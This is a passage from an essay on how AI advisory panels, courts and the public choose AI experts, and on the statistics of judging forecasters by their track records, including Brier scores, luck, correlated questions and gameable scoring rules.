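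Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission picks up to 60 panel members after an open call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries gets between one and three members, provided it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary fields. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

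The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a doctorate or equivalent experience, along with "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. Applicants had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One was model evaluation, with forecasting AI capabilities and risks given as an example. Applicants submitted only a CV, a declaration of interests and up to two pages on their motives and likely contribution. They could have mentioned a good forecasting record, but they could also have qualified by publishing papers on forecasting, even if they had never made an accurate forecast.

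The rules on conflicts of interest are much more exact. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term. They must declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments and any relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules. Former employees of AI providers can join, and the panel includes Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. The ban on current employees excludes many of the people who know most about the newest models, which is a serious drawback because companies publish so little.

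In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, objected to the national quotas before the Commission made its choice. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted people with a strong record of following the technology, exercising foresight and scrutinising companies' claims, and he would accept some with industry ties if enough others had none. These criteria come closer to choosing by accuracy, but he didn't explain how to measure a record of foresight.

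The panel that the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) had at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries. The published list has 49 nationals of the EU, Iceland and Norway, one more than the minimum for a panel of 60. The Commission therefore filled 11 of the 12 places open to people from elsewhere. This suggests that the quotas limited its choice, though outsiders can't tell whether the quotas made the panel worse.

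### The United Nations panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN chose its panel in a more openly political way. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked the Secretary-General to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution didn't bar AI company employees.

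More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, as Guterres reported in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Members receive no pay for their three-year term, which presumably favours people whose employers will keep paying them while they do the work. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Ressa's experience with disinformation is relevant to AI's effects on society, but her expertise is very different from Bengio's.

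The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports. The United States voted against it because it thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, complaining that the expert nominated by Russia helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Nobody in the reported debate asked whether the candidates had been right about AI before. Yet the UN describes the panel as an early-warning system that will help separate hype from reality, which will require members to be right about the future.

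Critics of the UN's AI panel have asked mainly for better rules on independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles and left the panel's rules of procedure open. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, a body of all member states sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest and preparing reports. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* calls for itemised public declarations from every member, much like those in the European Medicines Agency's searchable database. The IPCC keeps its members' declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

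The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. A separate advisory council would approve the membership, and up to three people with industry ties could join each working group. This plan would have given politicians a say without letting them write the science, but the Secretary-General would still have had to judge who the best experts were.

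The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the science on risks from advanced AI, depends much more on one person's judgement. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the government's *International AI Safety Report*. As chair, he appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, under the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominate someone to a separate panel that advises him on the content.

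This is quicker than an open call with 2,600 applicants, and a chair who knows the field can find good people whom a committee might miss. But a government chose the chair, and credentials alone can't explain why it chose Bengio over LeCun. Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so the same warning from all three groups would amount to fewer than three independent judgements, even though each group has many other members.

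### What a court requires

In American federal courts, each side finds and pays its own experts, and a judge decides whether the jury may hear them. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Since 2023 the rule has also stated that the side calling her must show that all of the following are more likely true than not:

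- Her specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- She has enough facts or data.
- Her methods are reliable.
- She has applied them reliably to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges assessing an expert's method could consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judges needn't apply every factor to every witness.

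The error rate is the factor closest to a track record. If a laboratory tests 1,000 samples whose contents it already knows and gets 12 wrong, its error rate is 1.2%, and a jury can use that figure. But suppose a witness gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035. Nobody will know the outcome before the trial ends, and even in 2036 the outcome alone won't prove her forecast right or wrong, because she allowed a 20% chance that AI wouldn't be able to.

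Her lawyer could offer her calibration as evidence instead, perhaps by showing that she gave 50 events an 80% chance each and 41 of them happened. The other side would reply that those forecasts were about test scores six months ahead, not office work a decade ahead. The Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The other side could raise that objection to most long-range forecasts about AI, although a judge could still admit one on other grounds.

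A judge faced a similar problem when Elon Musk sued OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed its founding commitments as a charity. Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI moved to exclude him, and The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* quotes its lawyers calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist". Local News Matters reported that, at a hearing in March 2026, OpenAI's lawyers accepted his academic credentials but argued that his opinions lacked a scientific basis.

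Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on four opinions in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology. | Admitted |
| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction. | Admitted |
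| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. | Admitted |
| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic. | Excluded |

The judge found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published widely on it, including on safety. OpenAI objected that his opinion about incentives rested on little besides his own word. She answered that he had long experience in the field, including policy work, and had cited evidence of huge private investment. Economists and political scientists also study the incentives of companies and governments, so Levy might see some trespassing here, but the judge treated experience around the industry as enough.

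The judge rejected Russell's opinion on catastrophe because of the probabilities of human extinction he cited. They were other people's estimates, and OpenAI complained that he hadn't analysed them himself. Its lawyer told the court that Russell put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which would compound to between about 10% and 26%. Musk's lawyers replied that they were citing industry leaders' estimates and confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own. The judge ruled that an expert can't simply pass on what others have said, and that such unsupported figures risked unfairly prejudicing the jury.

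The judge did not find that AI is safe or that Russell was wrong to worry. She also did not discuss an error rate for any of the four opinions. Her ruling leaves open what would happen if an expert produced his own probability of catastrophe by a method he could explain and defend.

Stuart Russell testified in the second week of the trial in Musk's case against OpenAI, and SecurityWeek reported that he charged $5,000 an hour. He told the jury about dangers ranging from discrimination to lost jobs. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, he was the only expert Musk called to testify about AI technology itself. A jury in this position hears the experts whom the two sides have found useful, and their views may not represent those of experts generally.

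### Whom journalists quote and whom the public believes

Journalists have no equivalent of Rule 702. In *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and projects. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may have changed, but reporters still get much of their AI news from companies launching products.

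A famous name can also help a forecast spread. The blogger reamby, in *The AI Expertise Crisis*, traces how a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC, that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, spread through policy documents, investor presentations and the press. She thinks the forecasters neglected how slowly institutions change. She may be right, but that is also a prediction, and 2030 hasn't arrived. Even then, nobody will be able to observe how large the economy would have been without AI, so we may never know how accurate PwC's forecast was.

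The public doesn't automatically adopt the views of people whom researchers classify as experts. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People may respect a scientist's technical knowledge and still reasonably doubt her optimism about society, so this gap doesn't show that the public distrusts AI scientists.

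### An early case for choosing by accuracy

The idea of choosing experts by their predictions is older than most AI research. Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher worked at RAND, which then advised the US Air Force on problems that no exact science could solve. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), they argued that expert judgement can be proper evidence in such fields, provided someone checks the experts. They proposed measuring how often an expert had given the highest probability to the correct answer, and how well calibrated her probabilities were.

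Helmer also helped develop the Delphi method, a way of combining experts' opinions without letting the most senior person dominate. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers then send round a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and everyone may revise their answers. In an early experiment, Norman Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest answer was initially about a hundred times the lowest, but after several rounds it was only about twice the lowest.

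The experiment showed that experts would converge, but nobody could check whether their answer was right. Delphi protects a group from some of the pressures of a meeting, but the organisers still have to decide whom to invite. They have usually chosen people by reputation, because Helmer and Rescher's test needs a supply of resolved questions, which most fields didn't have.

### How the AI safety community certifies its own experts

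People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI built another route to recognition, partly because universities long showed little interest in the subject. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the overlapping groups behind it, which have roots in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and in the study of threats to humanity's survival. The groups maintain themselves through online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

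A newcomer might post an argument on the forum LessWrong, where readers vote on it and the votes of well-regarded members can count for more. A good reception may help her win a place on a research fellowship, then a grant from a funder such as Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. This route, which may never require a doctorate, has let talented people enter the field quickly. The community's interest in forecasts and bets also gives its members more chances to build a track record than most academics have.

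Ahmed and colleagues argue that the way the community recruits people and the way it produces knowledge reinforce each other. If the same people write the arguments, vote on them, judge the prizes and advise the funders, their approval may add little to the opinion of a few leading members. Academic fields have this problem too, since professors review one another's papers and grants. But these fields have had longer to develop safeguards, and their members usually depend on more than a handful of funders.

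Recognition inside the community can now lead to official standing. The EU panel includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, organisations that test AI systems and study their safety. The Commission had good reason to want such people, because few professors can match their practical knowledge of the latest models. But the Commission may have relied on the reputation they already had in the community, and to that extent their seats on the panel don't independently confirm the community's judgement.

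### Credentials and balance against accuracy

Governments have good reasons to choose advisers by credentials and balance. A panel whose warnings could cost companies billions of euros needs authority as well as knowledge. The UK's representative told the UN General Assembly that trust in the panel's independence, rigour and range of perspectives was essential to its legitimacy. A government is more likely to accept unwelcome findings if people from its own region helped to write them. Published criteria and declarations of interest also let citizens and governments challenge an appointment, as Ukraine did.

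Much of the work isn't forecasting, either. Members of the EU panel need technical knowledge to advise on how to measure the computing power used to train a model, and a superforecaster without it would be little help. Choosing experts by their public forecasting records would also exclude people who lacked the time or inclination to make such forecasts. Many capable researchers, especially in poorer countries, have never entered a forecasting tournament.

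These arguments justify using credentials to decide who may advise, but they don't show that those advisers will be right about the future. Burgman's workshops and Tetlock's study give little reason to expect the most eminent candidates to forecast best. A balanced panel can also agree on a wrong answer, and its legitimacy will make the mistake more influential. Accuracy matters most when officials want early warning, because a panel that raises the alarm too late or too often fails at that job, however fairly its members were chosen.

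Officials could consider the accuracy of applicants' past predictions alongside their other criteria. Applicants could list their dated predictions and the outcomes, including the failures. Panel members could also record private probabilities before they discuss a question, much as specialists already do for LEAP. The EU panel's terms end in mid-2028, so by then the Commission could have two years of members' forecasts to consult when it decides whom to reappoint.

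## How long a record separates skill from luck?

Suppose the European Commission recorded its panel members' forecasts for two years and then scored them. The member with the best average score might be the best forecaster on the panel, or she might have been lucky. To judge which is more likely, the Commission would need to know how many questions the members answered and how much their probabilities differed. It would also need a scoring method that gave members no reason to exaggerate.

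### Why honest probabilities score best

A forecaster believes that a company has a 70% chance of releasing a new model by June. If she says 70%, her Brier score will be 0.09 if the company releases the model and 0.49 if it doesn't. By her own reckoning she has a 70% chance of the first score and a 30% chance of the second, so she expects 0.21 on average. She would expect a worse score from any other answer:

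| She says | Score she expects |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

This holds for any probability. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is, and her forecast can't change it. The other term, (q − p)², is her penalty for giving a probability other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

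Some scores look reasonable but aren't proper. If the organisers didn't square the gap, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by claiming to be certain.

The mathematician Niall MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that there are infinitely many proper scores. The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. The Brier score penalises errors near 0% and 100% much less, which makes it a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% worsens her expected Brier score by less than 0.0001.

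### How many questions it takes

Small errors worsen a forecaster's average score only slightly, while luck can change the score on a single question much more. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives it 50% while another gives it 60%. The first scores 0.25 whatever happens. The second scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so she is equally likely to win by 0.09 or lose by 0.11. Her average disadvantage is only 0.01, which takes many questions to detect.

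MacKay shows how to work out how many. Let X be the outcome, 1 or 0, and let two forecasters say q and r. The gap between their scores is

(X − q)² − (X − r)² = (r − q)(2X − q − r)

Once they have answered, only X is uncertain. Its variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so the variance of the gap between their scores on a question is at most (r − q)². Let δ be the typical difference between their probabilities, found by squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Over N independent questions, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N.

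If one of them knows the true probabilities, the other's average penalty is δ², so the better forecaster expects to lead by that much. Her expected lead reaches two standard deviations when δ² = 2δ/√N, which gives

N = 4/δ²

| Typical difference (δ) | Expected lead (δ²) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | about 45 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1,600 |

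A lead of two standard deviations is a conventional threshold. If two forecasters are equally good, luck alone would put the first that far ahead of the second only about 2% of the time. In MacKay's example, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 0.1 has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

The numbers in the table are too high for events that are far from 50-50, because luck affects their outcomes less. If every event had a 10% chance, the 400 questions needed would fall to about 144. But no real forecaster knows the true probabilities, and comparing two imperfect forecasters takes more questions. If one is typically off by 0.1 and the other by 0.15, and their errors are unrelated, the better one's expected lead is only 0.0125. It takes about 830 questions for that lead to reach two standard deviations.

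Even then, the better forecaster's lead will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because two standard deviations is only its average. So a record that shows no clear difference between two forecasters is weak evidence that they are equally good.

### The working rule of 100 questions

People who run forecasting tournaments have settled on a smaller number. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise organisers with enough resources to recruit thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. They also review quicker tests for organisers who can't wait. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, writing in the newsletter Telling the Future, also estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. That project, led by Mellers and Tetlock,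 won a forecasting tournament run by the research arm of the American intelligence agencies.

The working rule fits the calculation if δ is about 0.2. That is a large difference, with one forecaster typically saying 50% where the other says 30% or 70%. So 100 questions can separate a very good forecaster from a mediocre one, but are too few to rank very good forecasters against each other.

MacKay's department at the University of York runs a forecasting tournament for each football World Cup. He won in 2010, over 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002. His rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is more than 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. He could rank the top 15 to 20 players only to within about three to five places either way.

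A place in the top tenth over 100 varied questions is evidence of skill, but the difference between first and fourth place is usually indistinguishable from luck. Newspapers and conference organisers who introduce somebody as "the most accurate AI forecaster" are therefore usually claiming more precision than the record supports.

### The best of many

The two-standard-deviation threshold is meant for comparing two people chosen in advance. It is much too lenient for judging someone picked from a large group because of their results.

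If 1,000 people with no skill at prediction each guess ten coin flips, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, and there is a 62% chance that at least one of them will. Gardner makes the same point in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, about an octopus that became famous for picking World Cup winners. The odds of calling eight coin flips in a row are 1 in 256, and millions of people were predicting the matches, so some were bound to finish with perfect records.

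The same thing happens with Brier scores. Among 1,000 forecasters who are all as good as a baseline, about 23 will beat it by at least two standard deviations through luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the threshold has to rise to about 3.9 standard deviations. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the threshold, so it almost quadruples, from 400 to about 1,500 when δ is 0.1.

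Thousands of people have made public predictions about AI over the past decade, and nobody has a complete list. The few whom journalists now call prophetic drew attention because they were right. A listener can't properly correct for this selection without knowing how many others made predictions and were forgotten, but she should assume the number is large.

Testing the apparent winners again is an easier way to separate skill from luck than asking 1,500 questions. The person who guessed ten coin flips correctly will get about five of the next ten right.

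### Whether skill lasts

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) ran this kind of second test on a large scale in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. They analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made between 2011 and 2013 on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device and who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The intelligence agencies' research arm chose the questions, so the researchers could not pick topics that suited their forecasters.

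On average, the forecasters beat chance comfortably. They scored 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. (The study used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are about twice as large as they would be on the scale used above.)

After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted only about 15 questions each. On the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. If the early results had been pure luck, the groups would have scored about the same on these later questions.

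Fifteen questions were enough here, even though the calculation above calls for hundreds, because the researchers compared averages across 100 people. Averaging smooths out much of each person's luck. The result shows that the early leaders were, on average, more skilled than the early losers, but some individual leaders had probably just been lucky.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all the project's forecasters. Somebody two standard deviations better than average in one year would therefore typically be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. The correlation is too strong to be luck, but an outstanding forecaster's lead over the average usually shrinks the following year.

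Superforecasters did even better. Mellers's team reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that they stayed accurate for two years running, without the expected slide back towards the average. However, the researchers had put these forecasters, the top 2%, together in elite teams, whose members shared news and questioned one another more than other forecasters did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Teamwork may have hidden some decline.

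Conditions also mattered for the 743 ordinary forecasters. Those who worked in teams or had training in probability were more accurate. Many people stayed in the same conditions for both years, so some of what looks like lasting personal skill may have come from being in a good team. The analysis also included only people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, which left out anyone who lost interest.

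I don't think these doubts come close to explaining away the results, and few findings about forecasting rest on as much data. But the questions were open for 109 days on average, so the study shows skill at forecasting a few months ahead.

### When many questions are really one

The calculation of N assumes that the questions are independent. The Good Judgment Project's questions were fairly close to independent, since a Taiwanese election has little to do with Greece's credit rating, but the answers to many questions about AI progress depend on one underlying trend.

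Two forecasters might each answer 20 questions about whether AI will reach particular test scores by December, one giving every score a 70% chance and the other 40%. The first will be more accurate on nearly all the questions if a company releases a strong model in October, and the second will be if a chip shortage delays it until January.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such a record is worth. If n results have an average correlation of ρ, their average is as variable as the average of

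n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. The 20 questions carry the information of about two. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never rise above 1/ρ, which here is 2. Even a small correlation does damage when the record is long. With a correlation of 0.01, a record of 400 questions is worth about 80 independent ones.

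AI questions are correlated partly because the same few companies build the leading systems, using similar methods and chips from the same makers. One new model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and science on the same day. A fall in investment or a safety pause would also delay many milestones together. Nobody has measured a correlation that would apply to all such questions. The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, but not an absurd one for a batch of test scores due in the same month.

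The length of record needed depends on whether the forecasters' luck is correlated across questions. Both the events and the forecasters' answers affect this correlation. If one forecaster expected faster progress than her rival in programming but slower progress in robotics, a general speed-up would help her on some questions and hurt her on others. A good record built on such mixed forecasts is better evidence of detailed knowledge than one built on always expecting more progress, or always less.

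Organisers could make results depend less on the overall pace of AI progress by asking which of two milestones AI will reach first, since a general speed-up brings both forward. They could also spread questions over several years and include court cases, chip exports and hiring. But a forecaster whose main claim is to know how fast AI will progress overall gets only a few independent tests of that claim each decade, however well organisers choose the questions.

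### Choosing easy questions

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores without improving their forecasts. Someone who knows the true probability p of an event expects to score p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance but less than 0.05 for one with a 5% chance.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a good average score should skip some questions even if she knows the true probability exactly. If her average is 0.16, she should skip every question where that probability is between 20% and 80%. If her average is 0.09, a forecast of 40% will make it worse whatever happens, because the best score she can get on that question is 0.16.

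A sceptic could build an impressive record on AI this way while showing very little about when AGI will come. If she says every month for eight years that there is a 1% chance of AGI arriving that month, and it doesn't arrive, she will have 96 resolved questions and an almost perfect average Brier score of 0.0001.

The usual answer is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Mellers and colleagues adjusted each score for how well other people did on that question, so nobody gained by picking easy ones. The listener can similarly ask how a rival or a simple baseline would have scored on the sceptic's 96 questions, since almost anyone would have done about as well as the sceptic.

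Scoring forecasters against one another can distort which questions they answer. If everyone else gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, she can gain almost nothing by saying so, and a small gain may lower her average lead over the crowd. She will score better on questions where the crowd is badly wrong. Looking for those questions may be a good use of her time, but it can leave few of a tournament's best forecasters working on the questions its sponsors care about most.

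Adding up points instead of averaging them removes a forecaster's reason to skip questions, but it rewards answering more questions, even without skill. Sempere and Lawsen prove that under one such system, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question should copy the crowd's average rather than leave the question blank. One of them, then among the top 50 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who thoughtlessly copied the crowd on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. The simplest protection is to have someone else set the questions and have every forecaster answer all of them independently.

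### People who called the big one

Many reputations in AI rest on a single bold prediction that came true. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who go by intuition or overreact to a few signs predict them often and are sometimes right.

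Suppose that among 100 forecasters, 90 are careful and 10 are excitable. When a boom is coming, each careful forecaster has a 5% chance of predicting it. Each excitable one predicts a boom half the time, whether or not one is coming. In a year when a boom does come, about 4.5 careful forecasters and 5 excitable ones will have predicted it, so more than half of the people who were right will come from the worst tenth of the group. Judging forecasters on that year alone ignores the booms that the excitable ones predicted in other years.

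Denrell and Fang supported this idea with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economic forecasters. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they studied three years of forecasts of interest rates and inflation. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction, NYU Stern reports. The economists who had a big success by going against the majority were the worst forecasters over the longer run. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to a series of cranks.

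The finding comes from a short, narrow sample of three years of economic forecasts, and it applies most strongly when a listener knows nothing about the forecaster except one successful call. It doesn't mean that bold predictions are usually foolish or that a person who made one should be ignored. Somebody who said in 2019 that AI would soon write most computer programs may have had an excellent reason, but it helps to know what else she expected by now. If she also predicted driverless cars everywhere by 2022 and mass unemployment by 2024, her success looks more like the result of a habit of expecting a lot from AI. The same goes for a sceptic who correctly predicts the next slump in AI investment after predicting one every year since 2015.

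Probabilities make it easier to tell the two kinds of forecaster apart. If someone gave ten surprising developments a 20% chance each when others gave them 2%, and two happened, that person has been bold and well calibrated.

A lucky success can also bring real advantages. In Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell observes that luck often leads to more luck, because a firm that has a lucky year starts the next one ahead. An AI commentator who becomes famous for one lucky call may be invited to company briefings and get to talk with the people building the next model. She may then forecast better than her rivals, even though she knew no more than they did when she made the call.

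### Prizes for bold guesses

Tournaments that reward only the top forecasters create another problem. A proper score encourages honest forecasts from people who want the best average score, but someone who wants to come first may do better by giving more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Suppose the 1,000 coin-flip guessers state each guess with complete certainty, and one more person correctly gives every flip a 50% chance. After ten flips, she scores 0.25, and a guesser needs at least eight right to beat her. About 55 of them will do so, which means the only person with the right probabilities will finish around 56th. After 100 flips, a guesser would need at least 76 right to beat her, and almost certainly nobody will manage it.

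Sempere and Lawsen simulated a more realistic case, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others in a tournament of five questions. When she answered honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 10% expected if everyone had an equal chance. Distorting her answer to one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The incentive to distort any one answer became much weaker once there were about ten questions.

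Players near the top also respond to one another. MacKay expects that in the last few matches, somebody in second or third place will forecast 100% when she believes 55%, because she needs a surprise to win. He says he did the opposite when he was leading the 2010 tournament with a few matches to go, giving more cautious probabilities than he had calculated so that his head of department couldn't overtake him. To prevent such tactics, he suggests collecting all the forecasts before the first match and making any reward proportional to the score.

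Some scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Sempere and Lawsen examined one that several forecasting sites, including Good Judgment Open, were using in 2021. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign within two weeks, and otherwise she will certainly stay for the year. The forecasts from those two weeks make up the whole score if she resigns, but only 2/52 of it if she stays. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets her best expected score by forecasting 74% at the start. Good Judgment recruited new superforecasters from the top of this site, so the rule may have partly helped a few of them get recruited, although Sempere and Lawsen think that the original project would have won its tournament anyway.

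Prizes can also discourage forecasters from explaining themselves. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. Few people took part in the first round, and the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had started commenting less because sharing information helped his rivals. An official who needs reasons as well as probabilities may get more from forecasters if she pays them for both.

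## Can someone who knows nothing pass a forecasting test?

Suppose that rainy and dry days alternate in some town. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of those days, but her forecasts don't show which days will be rainy. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, compare forecasts like hers with two others. A forecaster who says 0% before every dry day and 100% before every rainy day is also perfectly calibrated. One who says 10% and 90% is not, because it never rains on his 10% days. Yet his forecasts are far more useful than the constant 50%, with a Brier score of 0.01 compared with 0.25 (lower is better).

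In the theory of testing, a strategic forecaster knows nothing about the events and chooses her forecasts only to pass the test. She knows less than the woman who always says 50%, who had to know that it rains half the time. Economists and statisticians have spent nearly thirty years working out when a strategic forecaster can pass.

### Staying calibrated whatever happens

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can stay calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days, provided she chooses some of her forecasts at random. If she didn't randomise, an opponent who controlled the weather and knew her rule could make it rain whenever she was about to forecast a chance of rain below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain on every day she gave a 30% chance of rain. When she randomises, he has to choose the weather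 before he knows her forecast.

A method that Foster published in 1999 shows how this can work. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and keeps a tally of how often it rained after each. If one of the numbers has matched its tally, she uses it. If none has, 0% must have been too low and 100% too high, so somewhere on the scale a number that has been too low sits just below one that has been too high. For example, it may have rained on 55% of her 40% days but on 35% of her 50% days. She then tosses a weighted coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Rain would improve the tally if she picked 50% and worsen it if she picked 40%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right weights, the two effects roughly cancel out on average, whatever the weather does, and over time her forecasts come to match how often it rained.

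A tester could respond by checking calibration in more detail. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days followed by two dry days. A constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated on odd days and on even days, but a tester who looks only at days that follow two dry ones will find that it always rains. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that such extra checks don't solve the problem, because a forecaster who randomises can eventually satisfy every check that a computer program could carry out, simultaneously.

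### Why other tests have the same problem

Calibration might simply be a bad test. But Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the difficulty is much more general, for any test that meets two conditions:

- The tester gives a verdict after a fixed number of days.
- Anyone who announces the true law of events passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever that law is.

The "law" means the true probabilities of everything that might happen. Both conditions seem reasonable for a fair test. Sandroni showed that a strategic forecaster can also pass any such test with at least 95% probability, whatever happens. The forecaster needs to know only the test (Olszewski 2015, *Calibration and Expert Testing*).

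Someone who knows nothing can pass a one-day test by forecasting a 50% chance of rain. If the tester failed that forecast whenever it rained, or whenever it stayed dry, he would have a 50% chance of failing a forecaster who truthfully said 50%, and he may accept only a 5% chance of failing someone who tells the truth.

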